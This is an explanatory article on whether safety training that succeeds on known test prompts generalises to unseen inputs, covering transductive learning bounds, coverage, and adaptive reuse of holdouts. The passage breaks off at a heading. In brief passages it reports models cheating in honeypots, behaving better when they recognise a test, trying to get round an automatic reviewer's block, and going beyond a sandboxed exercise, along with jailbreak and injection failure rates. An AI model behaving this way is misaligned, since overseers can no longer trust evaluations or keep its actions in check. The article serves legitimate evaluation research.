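# Transductive Shortcuts in Safety Training: Whether Good Behaviour on Known Test Prompts Carries Over to Unseen Inputs

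## Known prompts, unseen inputs and the shortcut between them

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests and act with care, then test whether the training worked. Often the developer already had the test prompts, or very similar ones, during training. A transductive shortcut is good behaviour on those prompts that results from the developer having them in advance and does not carry over to unseen inputs. The phrase is a description, not an established term. Researchers mostly write of overfitting, contamination or poor generalisation, but each of those terms also covers other problems.

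The word "transductive" comes from learning theory. Inductive learning means learning a rule that should hold for any future input from the same source, while transductive learning aims only to be right on a fixed set of test inputs, which the learner receives in advance without their answers. Vladimir Vapnik, who brought the word into computer science in the 1990s, thought the narrower aim was more sensible because someone who needs answers to ten particular questions should not have to solve the general problem first. That is good advice when only those ten questions matter, but the prompts in a safety test stand in for the millions of conversations that follow a model's release.

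### Where safety behaviour comes from

A chat model begins as a network trained to predict text, and developers add most of its safety behaviour afterwards. In supervised fine-tuning, people or other models write example requests with the replies the developer wants, and the model learns to imitate those replies. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own reply, a grader scores it, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes how current models combine the two. Supervised training needs complete demonstrations and gives the model an initial tendency to behave well, while reinforcement learning starts from malicious prompts and rewards safe behaviour. Agents, which are models that use tools such as a browser or a terminal over many steps, can learn in the same ways, with the grader assessing actions as well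 as words.

Filters are separate from the model. They check what passes between it and the user and step in on certain topics. In its launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic explained that a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, would answer queries on some topics. This happened in under 5% of sessions on average, and some of the requests caught were harmless. According to Anthropic's later announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Everyone can use it as Fable, behind strong safeguards, and approved organisations can use it as Mythos. A test of the whole product may therefore show little about what training did to the model, which is why OpenAI runs many of its safety tests with the filters off.

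### Red-teaming, evaluation and the shared pool

In red-teaming, people and, increasingly, other models search for inputs that make a model misbehave. They usually find jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer a request it would otherwise refuse, and prompt injections, which are instructions planted in material the model reads, such as a web page. A safety evaluation runs the model on a set of prompts or staged scenarios. Its basic result is the failure rate, the share of inputs on which the model does what its safety training should have prevented.

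xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) contains a typical refusal test. The company put thousands of harmful queries to the model in several languages, and another model judged whether the answers were refusals. xAI then ran the same queries again with jailbreak text added to the user's message or to the system message (the standing instructions that precede a conversation). All of the resulting scores rest on one list of queries.

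Training prompts tend to come from the same source as test prompts, mostly because working attacks are hard to find and the same attack can be used for both training and testing. *StepSafe* (2026), a project on timely intervention in agents' actions, used red-teaming to add 512 records of unsafe behaviour to its training data, each with a harmless counterpart, chiefly to cover kinds of failure that ordinary agents rarely commit. OpenAI uses GPT-Red, a model trained to write attacks, both to generate training prompts and to measure progress. Wallace and colleagues say that models trained on a small pool of attacks "quickly overfit to the specific attack patterns" in it and stay vulnerable to attackers who adapt. Their remedy is a far larger and more varied pool.

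Failures in ordinary use can also inform both training and testing. The main refusal benchmark in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) consists of conversations representative of hard cases from real use. OpenAI built it around cases that its existing models handled badly, because older tests had become too easy to distinguish one model from the next. Developers also most want to fix these cases. Even if nobody trains on the benchmark conversations themselves, the people fixing the failures and the people testing for them are likely to be working from the same records.

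It is hard to tell from published scores how much the pool matters. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives one rough comparison. OpenAI trained Astra against a GPT-Red-style automated attacker, and in GPT-Red's own tests the model withstood 99.79% of attempted injections through third-party content. Against 1,810 curated attacks from an arena run by Gray Swan, an outside security firm, at least one of 15 attempts succeeded in an estimated 8.5% of cases. The first figure is per attempt, while the second covers 15 attempts. If attempts were independent, a failure rate of 0.21% per attempt would grow to about 3% over 15, still well short of 8.5%. But the curated attacks may simply be harder, which would explain the remaining gap just as well as overfitting does.

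### Three ways of knowing a test in advance

Known prompts are test or red-team prompts that the developer had before finishing training or model selection. Unseen inputs are deployment inputs that nobody had during training or selection. "Had" can mean several things, which differ in how much of the test gets into the model.

In true transduction, the developer has the test prompts but not the graded answers. Suppose an outside tester sends the developer 200 scenarios but keeps the marking scheme. The developer could search its own labelled data for the examples most similar to those scenarios and train on those examples. In safety work this case is rarer than it looks, because the prompt often reveals the answer. If a list contains only requests that a model should refuse, every answer is "refuse".

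Training on the test means training a model on the test prompts together with the desired answers. In reinforcement learning, the answers don't have to be written down. A prompt and a grader are enough, because the reward steers the model toward whatever the grader accepts.

In adaptive reuse, the developer never trains on the test prompts but repeatedly chooses among models or settings by their scores on one test set. Each choice lets a little information about the test into the final model, even if the people choosing have never read the prompts. A single such adjustment is ordinary engineering. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a summary in which OpenAI reports adjusting both models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests after it saw their resistance to jailbreaks slip. If the adjusted models are then graded on the same jailbreaks, their new scores partly depend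 on the old ones.

Contamination is the presence of test material in training data, intended or not, and it can lead to any of these by accident. A benchmark posted on the web may end up in the next training corpus. Prompts alone give the model roughly what true transduction would, while prompts with reference answers amount to training on the test. A developer who then picks the best-scoring of several candidate models may unknowingly pick the most contaminated one.

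Accidental contamination does not always make a model look safer. The forum post *Published safety prompts may create evaluation blind spots* reports that Qwen 3 and Llama 3, two model families with downloadable weights, committed violations significantly more often on the exact published prompt and on equivalents of about the same length. Perhaps the circulating copies of the prompt included compliant answers. Whatever the cause, this would be contamination without a transductive shortcut, because the models behaved badly on the known prompt.

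Keeping test questions secret helps prevent accidental contamination, but it does less to prevent the developer from using them. OpenAI describes a set of biology questions that it wrote with the firm Gryphon Scientific as uncontaminated because the set has never been published. No web crawl can pick up those questions, but OpenAI has them and could run them on every candidate model. Strictly, a held-out set is one used for neither training nor model selection.

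Setting prompts aside at random is also a weaker safeguard than it seems. Prompts come in families, groups made from one template, scenario, attack type or author, and a model trained on nine members of a family has already seen much of what the tenth contains. OpenAI's fixed jailbreak test for Astra accounts for this by taking half of its prompts from an attacker model that produced no training data. This rules out training on that attacker's prompts, but not selecting a model by its score on them. A temporal split allows material from before a certain date to be used in development and reserves later material for testing. One of Astra's tests is similar, because OpenAI built it after the model's training had ended. It examines what an agent does after an automatic reviewer blocks one of its actions. Astra never tried to get round the block, while its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in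 5% of runs.

### Fifty requests

Two hypothetical models are trained on the same list of 50 harmful requests. One learns to refuse anything that contains certain phrases from the list, while the other refuses requests based on what they ask for. A tester then writes 50 new requests that ask for the same things in other words, and 50 harmless ones that share phrases with the list, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer process. The numbers below are invented.

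| Requests refused | Model that goes by wording | Model that goes by what is asked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 listed harmful requests | 50 | 50 |
| 50 harmful requests, reworded | 6 | 48 |
| 50 harmless requests with similar phrases | 40 | 1 |

Both models score 100% on the list, so further testing on it won't tell them apart. They differ in the carry-over gap, which is the failure rate on unseen or fresh prompts minus the failure rate on known ones. The gap is 88 percentage points for the model that goes by wording (44 failures on 50 unseen prompts and none on known ones) and 4 for the other. Both models were trained on the whole list, so the larger gap comes not from seeing the prompts in training but from learning nothing from them that applies to other prompts.

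How much harm the gap does depends on coverage, the share of deployment inputs that the known prompts represent. With coverage *c*, the failure rate in use is

*c* × (failure rate on known prompts) + (1 − *c*) × (failure rate on the rest).

If the rewordings are a fair sample of the harmful requests that don't repeat the list, the model that goes by wording fails on 4.4% of all the harmful requests users send when 95% of those requests repeat the list, and on about 70% when only 20% do. Coverage is hard to determine, because someone has to decide how close a request must be to a listed one before the list "represents" it.

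A carry-over gap also does not prove that there is a shortcut, because the fresh prompts may be harder. If they are, a model with no exposure to the list would show a gap too.

### Recognising a test without having seen it

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains that the model may state this recognition in its output or reasoning, or it may be visible only in the model's internal activity. Evaluation awareness is easy to confuse with the transductive shortcut because both can produce good scores that do not carry over. A model using the shortcut has learned particular inputs and does not need to know what a test is, whereas an evaluation-aware model can behave differently even on an entirely new prompt because the situation looks staged.

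A small experiment separates the effect of labelling a task as a test from the effect of familiarity with its content fairly cleanly. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, ran Claude Fable 5.2 on a honeypot, a staged task with a planted opportunity to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, and in 7% when a line added at the top described the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The previous version, Fable 5.1, cheated in 57% of runs without the line and 53% with it. The task was the same in both conditions, so familiarity with its content cannot account for the drop. The experiment took a couple of days and used a single environment, and peralice presents it as very tentative.

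A model can also recognise a test to different degrees. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a study at OpenAI, telling an agent only that it was under evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it the right objective of the evaluation or a wrong one changed its success rate substantially, in opposite directions. All six models in the study did worse in evaluation than in comparable real use, so what a model believes about a test can also lower its score.

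Learning a shortcut and recognising tests can each lead to the other. Suppose a developer rewards good behaviour in hundreds of staged scenarios that share certain marks, such as invented company names and passwords left in easily found files. The model may come to treat these marks as the cue for good behaviour, and so learn to recognise tests. A model that already recognises tests may instead behave well whenever training looks like one. Training then has nothing to correct, and the model's behaviour elsewhere stays the same.

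In the Astra card, OpenAI writes that evaluations in which a model reasons about how it will be graded "can be treated similarly to contaminated evals". That seems right as a warning about the score, but the two problems need different fixes. New prompts expose a shortcut, but they don't reduce evaluation awareness if they look as staged as the old ones.

### What a developer can know in advance

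Some inputs are known in advance. People repeatedly ask for the same dangerous things, and anyone, including attackers, can read published scenarios. Regression tests rerun old failures to check that they stay fixed, as OpenAI did for Astra with jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing. For inputs like these, behaving well on the known list is a large part of the goal, and Vapnik's narrower aim is reasonable. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) accordingly classifies its fixed tests as measuring known risks.

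The GPT-5.5 Instant card shows how quickly scores on such a test can approach the maximum. Against known injection attacks through connectors (links between a chat model and outside services), GPT-5.1 Instant scored 0.561 and GPT-5.2 Instant 0.992, and the two later models stayed at that level. OpenAI has since retired the test as saturated. It is useful that the listed attacks had largely stopped working, but the score doesn't measure how the models would do against new attacks. In the same card, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 Instant did worse than its predecessor against jailbreakers who adjust their approach during a conversation. OpenAI called that result directional rather than definitive, and it concerns a different kind of attack.

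A list of known prompts cannot include a tool released after training, an attack nobody has thought of yet, or a user whose circumstances the prompt writers never imagined. On OpenAI's own honeypot, built around very difficult hacking exercises, Astra never attacked the planted target. The UK's AI Security Institute then wrote a new simulation, modelled on recent cases in which AI models had attacked real open-source projects. Astra went beyond the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. OpenAI had not built honeypot training environments to match its own test, so the difference between the two tests is not evidence of a transductive shortcut. Low coverage is enough to explain it, perhaps together with the model's frequent suspicion that the institute's environment was simulated.

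## What transductive learning theory guarantees, and for which inputs

If a learner knows its test inputs in advance, learning theory can guarantee an upper limit on its failure rate on those inputs. The guarantee assumes a random draw, which safety training usually lacks. It doesn't cover any other input, such as the new simulation that the UK institute wrote for Astra.

### Vapnik's two settings

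Vapnik set up the problem in two ways. In the fixed-sample setting, usually called Setting 1, the full sample contains *m* + *u* inputs. The learner receives the correct labels for *m* of them, chosen at random without replacement. It sees the other *u* inputs without labels and is scored by its error rate on them. In the common-source setting, or Setting 2, the labelled inputs and the test inputs all come independently from one probability distribution, and the learner again sees the test inputs without labels.

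In the fixed-sample setting, the full sample can contain anything. *Explicit Learning Curves for Transduction and Application to Clustering and Compression Algorithms* (Derbeko, El-Yaniv and Meir, 2004) points out that the only randomness is in which points from the sample are chosen for training. A developer could fill the sample with 200 prompts that no user would ever send, and the theorems would hold for those 200.

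Theorists mostly prove results for the fixed-sample setting because those results also hold in the common-source setting. Drawing *m* inputs and then *u* more from one source is equivalent to drawing all *m* + *u* together and splitting them at random, so a bound that holds for any full sample applies there too. Neither setting covers inputs that turn up later. *Stability Analysis and Learning Bounds for Transductive Regression Algorithms* (Cortes, Mohri and colleagues, 2009) states in its definition of the problem that "no other test example is ever considered".

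### Vapnik's advice and his reason for it

In *The Nature of Statistical Learning Theory*, Vapnik (1999) advised anyone with limited data to "try to avoid solving a more general problem as an intermediate step", because the general problem usually takes far more data than the particular one.

Vapnik illustrates this with the task of separating two groups of points, each normally distributed in *n* dimensions. One approach is to estimate both distributions and calculate the boundary from them, although separating the groups doesn't require knowing the distributions. This boundary has *n*(*n* + 3)/2 coefficients, or 5,150 when *n* is 100. It also depends on the inverses of estimated covariance matrices, so small errors in the estimates can make it very inaccurate. A straight boundary has only *n* parameters, here 100, and Vapnik reports that the more complex one seldom works in practice when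 there are many dimensions.

In his chapter of *Semi-Supervised Learning* (Chapelle, Schölkopf and Zien, 2006), Vapnik recommends transduction when only a function's values at certain points matter, which means estimating those values instead of the whole function. One of his examples is reading a handwritten zip code. Because the same person wrote all the digits, a system can gain by reading them together and adapting to that handwriting, then starting afresh with the next envelope. In another example, from the 1970s, he and a colleague used data from one medical clinic to classify patients from another. Their results improved significantly when they took the new patients into account during learning.

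In both examples the inputs at hand are the only ones that matter, which isn't true of the prompts in a safety test.

### One bound, worked through

Imagine a developer with 200 prompts, some harmful and some harmless, who wants a model that refuses the right ones. Expert reviewers are expensive, so they decide on the right response for only 100 prompts, which a lottery picks. Ten candidate models already exist. Derbeko and colleagues prove a bound that holds for all the candidates at once:

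failure rate on the other prompts ≤ failure rate on the reviewed prompts + *B* × √[ ((*m* + *u*)/*u*) × ((*u* + 1)/*u*) × (ln(1/*p*) + ln(1/*δ*)) / (2*m*) ]

| Symbol | Meaning | Value here |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *m* | Prompts that the lottery picked for review | 100 |
| *u* | The remaining prompts | 100 |
| *B* | The largest possible loss on one prompt, which is 1 if the model simply fails or succeeds | 1 |
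| *p* | The weight the developer gives a candidate before seeing any labels (all weights add up to 1) | 1/10 |
| *δ* | The accepted probability that the lottery misleads | 0.05 |

The two logarithms are 2.30 and 3.00, so the square root is √(2 × 1.01 × 5.30/200), or 0.231. If a candidate handles all 100 reviewed prompts correctly, its failure rate on the other 100 is at most 23.1%, with 95% confidence. This confidence level means that at least one of the ten candidates would break the bound in at most 5% of the lottery's possible draws.

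The term with *p* accounts for choosing among several models. With a single candidate, fixed beforehand, *p* is 1 and the allowance for bad luck falls from 23.1 to 17.4 percentage points. Reviewing more prompts reduces the allowance more. With ten candidates, 1,000 reviewed prompts and 1,000 others, it is 7.3 points. If reviewers look at 100 prompts and only ten others remain, it rises to 56.6 points, partly because one failure among ten prompts is a failure rate of 10%.

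These figures are loose, and direct counting gives a much tighter bound in this case. A model that fails on eight of the 200 prompts shows no failures in the reviewed half only if the lottery leaves out all eight, which has a probability of 0.34%. With ten such models, the probability that at least one shows no failures is at most 3.4%. So a candidate with no failures on the reviewed prompts fails on at most seven of the others, again with at least 95% confidence. Vapnik's original bound uses this kind of exact counting, but evaluating it generally takes a computer. Derbeko and colleagues gave up some accuracy to get a more readable formula, and they recommend the exact version for small samples.

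### What the unlabelled test inputs add

The calculation so far has not used the content of the other 100 prompts. That content can enter through *p*, because the developer may look at all 200 prompts before setting the weights, as long as nobody has seen the labels.

With 200 prompts and two possible responses to each, there are 2^200 patterns of right responses. If each pattern gets the same weight, the allowance is 120 percentage points and the bound is useless. If the prompts fall into five obvious families, and the developer considers only patterns that give every member of a family the same response, 32 patterns remain and the allowance drops to 25.5 points. Derbeko and colleagues analyse a learning method of this kind, which groups all the inputs first and then uses the labelled ones to choose a response for each group. An inductive learner can't tailor its weights on patterns to the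 test inputs because it hasn't seen them.

The gain depends on the families being real. *Minimax Lower Bounds for Realizable Transductive Classification* (Tolstikhin and Lopez-Paz, 2016) shows that without any such assumption, the unlabelled test inputs bring no significant benefit in the worst case. The result covers realisable problems, where some rule in the class under consideration gets every label right. It also requires at least as many test inputs as labelled ones and a finite VC dimension. The VC dimension, *d*, measures the flexibility of a class of rules as the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible pattern.

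The proof in the fixed-sample setting starts with *d* inputs of this kind, labels each by a coin toss, and fills the full sample with copies of them. If the random draw puts no copy of an input among the labelled ones, the learner has to guess that input's label, even if it knows the input is on the test list. Every learner therefore has an expected error rate of at least (*d* − 1)/(16*m*) on some full sample. With *d* = 17 and *m* = 100 labelled inputs, that is 1%.

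Learners that ignore the unlabelled inputs reduce their error almost as fast as this limit allows. In the fixed-sample setting, choosing a rule that fits the labelled inputs matches the limit up to a logarithmic factor. In the common-source setting, taking a majority vote among many such rules matches the corresponding limit up to a constant. The guaranteed error can still be far above the limit. With *d* = 17 and 10,000 inputs in each group, the lower limit on expected error is 0.01%, while the guarantee for the single-rule method is 2.8%. Using the unlabelled inputs therefore cannot improve the rate of learning in general, but it could still reduce error by a sizeable constant factor.

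In September 2026, Yang's *Even Sharper Bounds for Transductive Learning and Its Applications* tightened the upper bound on the error for realisable problems of this kind to the order of *d* × ln(e*m*/*d*)/*m*. Yang's earlier bound had the same main term plus a term that grew with the confidence required, which the new proof removes. The upper bound is still larger than the lower bound by a factor of ln(e*m*/*d*), which is about 5.6 when *d* is 10 and *m* is 1,000. These bounds apply to inputs on the list. Yang describes the transductive objective as average loss on the observed test inputs, and only the inductive objective as concerning future observations.

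For safety training, the worst-case result suggests that seeing test prompts without their answers need not help a developer much. It may help more in practice, because real prompts come in families that language models are good at recognising. But when a model does far better on known prompts than on others, the answers or the grader are a more obvious explanation than the prompts alone.

### Why the guarantee stops at the list

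The argument behind bounds of this kind is short enough to follow in full:

1. Take a model that existed before the lottery. It fails on some number *k* of the *m* + *u* prompts. Nobody knows *k*, but it is a fixed number.
2. The lottery picks *m* prompts, and every possible set of *m* is equally likely. The failure rate among them is therefore probably close to *k*/(*m* + *u*), the rate in the full sample.
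3. The remaining failures are all in the test set. If reviewers find few failures among the *m* prompts, then *k* is probably small, and so is the number left over.
4. With several candidates, add up the probabilities of being misled about each of them.

Every quantity here is a count over the full sample, so the model's behaviour on a prompt outside the sample has no effect on *k*, the score or the bound.

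Transductive theory counts two rules as one if they give the same answers on the whole sample, so an infinite class of rules shrinks to at most 2^(*m* + *u*), where *m* and *u* are the numbers of labelled and unlabelled inputs. Derbeko and colleagues note that inductive learning can't group rules this way. In his chapter of *Semi-Supervised Learning*, Vapnik suggests that if new data arrive after all, the learner could find the best group of rules that agree on the known inputs and then choose some function from that group for the new ones. The transductive bound can't guide that choice, because every rule in the group has the same score on the known inputs.

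A bad member of the group is easy to build. This learner stores the 200 prompts in a table with the right response to each. It gives the stored response when a prompt matches an entry and otherwise complies with whatever the user asks. It is perfect on all the known prompts, whichever of them the lottery picks, but fails on every harmful request that isn't in the table.

Such a table proves only that a perfect score on the list is compatible with any behaviour on other inputs. Nobody deploys one as a safety measure, and a neural network that learns to refuse 200 requests will usually refuse some similar ones too. Experiments are needed to find out how far real training carries over.

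### What a third set would need

Suppose users will send 800 more prompts next month. The argument above would apply to them only if they were part of the random draw too. Someone would have to pool all 1,000 prompts and decide at random which ones reviewers label, which ones the learner sees without labels and which ones stay hidden. The reviewed prompts would then fairly represent the hidden ones as well. *The price of multi-group transductive learning* (2026) describes the underlying assumption as treating training and test points as exchangeable, which means that any input could just as well have been used for either. It contrasts this with online learning, where test points always come after training. Deployment is much more like online learning, because users send new prompts after the model is trained.

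Random assignment gives a useful guarantee only if there is also a limit on what the learner can memorise. The bound requires the set of candidates to be fixed before the draw, but the lookup table's contents depend on which 200 prompts the learner sees. To cover every possible table, the developer would have to spread the weights over all the ways of choosing 200 prompts from 1,000. The term ln(1/*p*) would then be about 497, and with 100 reviewed prompts the allowance would be 167 percentage points, so the bound rightly guarantees nothing about the table.

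When both conditions hold, there are inductive guarantees for future inputs. Vapnik explains in *Semi-Supervised Learning* that the classical proofs first bound the difference between a rule's error rates on two samples, which is a transductive result, and then average over unseen samples. The averaging is valid because all the inputs are assumed to come from the same source. A developer would have to defend that assumption, and a good score on the known prompts is no evidence for it.

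Setting prompts aside at random doesn't supply that evidence either. Tolstikhin, Blanchard and Kloft (2014), in *Localized Complexities for Transductive Learning*, mention that cross-validation, which trains on part of a data set and tests on the rest, draws its parts without replacement from one pool. That makes it a case of the fixed-sample setting. If a developer holds back a random fifth of the red-team prompts, the score on that fifth is good evidence about the pool of red-team prompts. How well it predicts behaviour on users' messages depends on how much those messages resemble the pool.

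### Where safety training departs from the theory

Parts of the theory fit safety training well. The bounds can handle a loss like a grader's verdict that a model failed or succeeded, and it doesn't matter how strange the prompts are. But a transductive learner has to infer the labels of the test inputs, while a developer usually has them already, if only in the form of a grader.

If training uses all the prompts together with their answers, they are all among the *m* labelled inputs and *u* is zero. The formula divides by *u*, so it is undefined when there are no test inputs. A failure rate of 0.5% on those prompts is then a training error. It shows that training had its intended effect on them, but it isn't a prediction about any other prompts.

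Known and unseen prompts also aren't drawn at random from a common pool. Red-teamers keep a prompt because it made some model misbehave, users write whatever suits them, and attackers look for things the developer missed. This mismatch can make a model look better or worse than it is. When a list consists mainly of hard cases, as OpenAI's benchmark for GPT-5.5 Instant does, the failure rate on it may well be higher than in ordinary use.

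Specialists disagree about how far test inputs may differ from training inputs. *Semi-Supervised Learning* ends with an invented discussion between three researchers, which the editors based on real ones. One researcher holds that the test set can come from anywhere, another objects that test points have to be meaningful, and the third would require them to come from the training distribution or a related one. One proposal in the discussion is to add each new input to the unlabelled points when it arrives and run the learner again. A released model with fixed weights doesn't do this. Developers do something similar when they collect failures from use and train the next version on them, but by then the model has already given its bad answers.

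The clinic example is more encouraging. The labels came from one clinic and the test patients from another, so patients were not randomly assigned to the two groups, but knowing the test patients still helped. A developer might likewise benefit from adapting a model to unlabelled records of real use. The bound doesn't apply in that case, so the developer would have to try it to find out.

### From the known prompts to deployment

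Without random assignment, one can still ask how a score on known prompts relates to failures in use. The coverage formula from the example of the fifty requests gives the answer, with *c* again the share of deployment inputs that the known prompts represent:

deployment failure = *c* × (failure on known) + (1 − *c*) × (failure on unseen)

The formula holds for any model because it only adds up the failures in two groups of inputs. But using the reported test score as the "failure on known" assumes that the model does as well on the represented deployment inputs as on the test prompts. If the model has memorised exact wordings, or if the developer picked it for its score on these prompts, the reported failure rate will be too low.

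Suppose a model has a reported failure rate of 0.5%, a failure rate of 8% on unseen inputs, and a coverage of 0.6. Of 1,000 deployment inputs, 600 are of a known kind and produce 3 failures, while the other 400 produce 32. The deployment failure rate is therefore 3.5%, seven times the reported rate. Even a perfect score on the known prompts would only lower it to 3.2%.

| Coverage | Failure rate in deployment | Multiple of the reported rate |
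| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.99 | 0.575% | 1.15 |
| 0.9 | 1.25% | 2.5 |
| 0.6 | 3.5% | 7 |
| 0.2 | 6.5% | 13 |
| 0 | 8% | 16 |

The formula is equivalent to the reported rate plus (1 − *c*) times the carry-over gap. In the example, the gap is 7.5 percentage points, and 40% of it, or 3 points, is added to the reported rate. A developer can reduce this excess by training a model whose good behaviour carries over better or by making the list more representative, but not by adding prompts that resemble the existing ones.

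The analysis so far assumes that coverage depends on what users happen to send. An adversary who knows or guesses what is on the list can avoid it entirely, which reduces coverage to zero for that person and makes the failure rate 8%. That rate assumes the adversary picks unseen inputs at random and tries only once. With 15 independent attempts at 8% each, the chance of at least one success is about 71%. An attacker who can find the model's weak points will succeed more often, and the average failure rate over unseen inputs doesn't limit how much more often.

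### When the list is nearly everything

In some tasks *c* is close to 1, and transduction is the right aim. Tolstikhin and Lopez-Paz give the example of finding where a certain person is named in a thousand hours of recorded speech, when there is only enough money to label a small part by hand. Cortes and colleagues mention scoring known documents for a search engine and predicting values for the nodes of a fixed biological network. The theory applies as it stands to these tasks because all the inputs exist before learning starts and the analyst can choose at random which ones to label.

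Some safety tasks have the same form. A company may want to find the abusive messages in an archive that will never grow, or offer an assistant that accepts only 300 menu choices. It can check all 300 choices, so the lookup table criticized above would be a good product. Published jailbreaks partly fit this form, because people keep copying and pasting them.

The coverage a developer needs depends on the model's failure rate on unseen inputs. With the figures above, coverage of about 93% keeps the deployment rate within twice the reported rate. If the model failed on half of all unseen inputs, coverage would have to be 99%. A developer can't determine the failure rate on unseen inputs from the known prompts, and coverage measured today stays valid only as long as people keep sending the same kinds of requests. Coverage also differs between users. It may be 99% for a company's ordinary customers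 and zero for someone trying to get around the list.

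## What repeated tuning against one test set does to its score

In adaptive reuse, developers compare checkpoints (copies of a model saved at different points in training), system prompts, filters and training data mixes by their scores on the same safety test, and keep whatever scores best. Some of the best option's advantage comes from luck with those particular prompts and doesn't carry over to unseen inputs.

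### A hundred equally safe candidates

Suppose a developer has 100 candidate models that all have a true failure rate of 5%, and tests each one independently on 200 prompts. Each candidate fails on 10 prompts on average. Any one candidate has only a 0.9% chance of failing on three or fewer, but the chance that at least one of the 100 does so is about 60%. If the developer picks the candidate with the fewest failures, that count will be about 3 on average, for a reported failure rate of around 1.6%. The chosen model will still fail on about 5% of fresh prompts.

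The standard 95% confidence interval for 3 failures in 200 is about 0.3% to 4.3%, which excludes the true rate. That interval is valid for a model chosen before the test, but not for one chosen because it scored best of a hundred models on that test.

| Candidates, each with a true failure rate of 5% | Prompts | Lowest failure count expected | Reported failure rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 200 | 10 | 5% |
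| 10 | 200 | 5.6 | 2.8% |
| 100 | 200 | 3.2 | 1.6% |
| 100 | 2,000 | 76 | 3.8% |
| 100 that behave identically on 180 of the prompts | 200 | 9 | 4.5% |

The effect is much weaker when candidates are correlated. If all 100 behave identically on 180 prompts and differ independently on the other 20, choosing the top scorer can select for good luck only on those 20. Real candidates are often closely related, for example checkpoints from one training run, so the independent case is close to a worst case for models that nobody adapted to earlier scores.

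### When each score guides the next attempt

The transductive bound worked through earlier allowed for choosing among ten candidates, but only if the developer fixed them beforehand. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, put the possible error for *k* models fixed in advance and *n* test items at about √(log *k*/*n*). If an engineer looks at the last score before deciding what to try next, the possible error can grow to about √(*k*/*n*). With 100 models and 10,000 items, ignoring constants, it rises from 2 percentage points to 10. According to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), the guarantee for an ordinary holdout becomes vacuous once there are as many models as test items.

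*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that produces an error of this size. The attacker submits random answer sheets to a yes/no test with secret answers, keeps the sheets that got at least half right, and takes a majority vote among them on every question. The kept sheets are, on average, right slightly more than half the time, and the vote combines these small advantages. The final sheet scores well above 50% on the test but does no better than chance on any other question.

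Repeated tuning against a test set can inflate the score even when nobody intends an attack. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated an analyst following a common routine on data whose 10,000 attributes had no relation to the label. The analyst looked for attributes that correlated with the label in the training data, checked each one against a holdout of 10,000 examples, and combined the best 500 that passed. The classifier scored over 63% on the holdout, although no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%.

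A developer could do much the same with a system prompt by trying 50 optional sentences one at a time, keeping those that lowered the failure rate, and then running the same test on all the kept sentences together.

### The reusable holdout

The safe remedy is to use a fresh holdout after every evaluation, which is expensive. Dwork and colleagues offer an algorithm, Thresholdout, that answers the analyst's queries about the holdout while limiting what each answer reveals. It builds on their *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014), which connected the problem with differential privacy. An algorithm is differentially private if changing any one record in the data barely changes the distribution of its output. Someone who sees only such outputs learns little about individual test items and so can't fit a model to them.

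In a safety setting, the training set would be prompts the developer can use freely, and each query would ask for a candidate's failure rate. Thresholdout then works as follows:

1. It computes the failure rate on the free prompts and on the holdout.
2. It compares the difference with a threshold, such as 0.01, plus some random noise.
3. If the difference is below the noisy threshold, it returns the rate on the free prompts. The developer learns only that the holdout roughly agrees.
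4. If the difference is above it, it returns the holdout rate with noise added and subtracts one from a budget, *B*.
5. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

The guarantee is that, with high probability, every answer is within a chosen tolerance of the true rate until the developer has submitted *B* candidates whose rates on the free prompts are off by more than half that tolerance. The required holdout size grows only with the logarithm of the number of queries, so a developer who rarely overfits the free prompts can make a very large number of queries.

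The constants are much less favourable. For 100 queries, a budget of 10, a tolerance of 5 percentage points and 95% confidence, the theorem requires about 55 million holdout prompts. Dwork and colleagues didn't intend those constants for direct use. They chose much looser settings in their noise experiment, and Thresholdout still prevented the overfitting with 10,000 examples. A developer with 200 prompts could rely on neither the proof nor that experiment.

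### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt had in mind competitions such as those on Kaggle, where teams repeatedly submit predictions and a public leaderboard shows their scores. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can accurately score many more than *n*² adaptively chosen submissions on *n* test items. Blum and Hardt avoid this limit by requiring the leaderboard to be accurate only about the best submission so far.

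The Ladder stores one number, the record, which is the lowest error it has published so far. When a team submits a model, the Ladder computes the model's error on the hidden test set. If that error is lower than the record by more than a fixed step, the Ladder rounds it to the nearest multiple of the step and publishes it as the new record. Otherwise it publishes the old record again, so the team can't tell how far the submission fell short.

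Because errors lie between 0 and 1, the record can fall only a limited number of times, and the other rounds leak almost no information. With a suitable step, the published record is within (log(*kn*)/*n*)^(1/3) of the best true error, up to a constant factor. This bound depends only logarithmically on the number of submissions, *k*, while the error of an ordinary leaderboard can grow with √*k*. A second version sets the step with a statistical test. Blum and Hardt ran it on 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle contest and got almost the same rankings as Kaggle.

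This bound is also too loose to be useful on small tests. With 200 prompts, 100 submissions and 95% confidence, it allows an error of more than 50 percentage points whatever the step size. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that if one participant holds several accounts, each with its own record, the test data the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Several teams inside one company would face a similar problem if each tracked its own best score on a shared safety test.

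### Old benchmarks that held up

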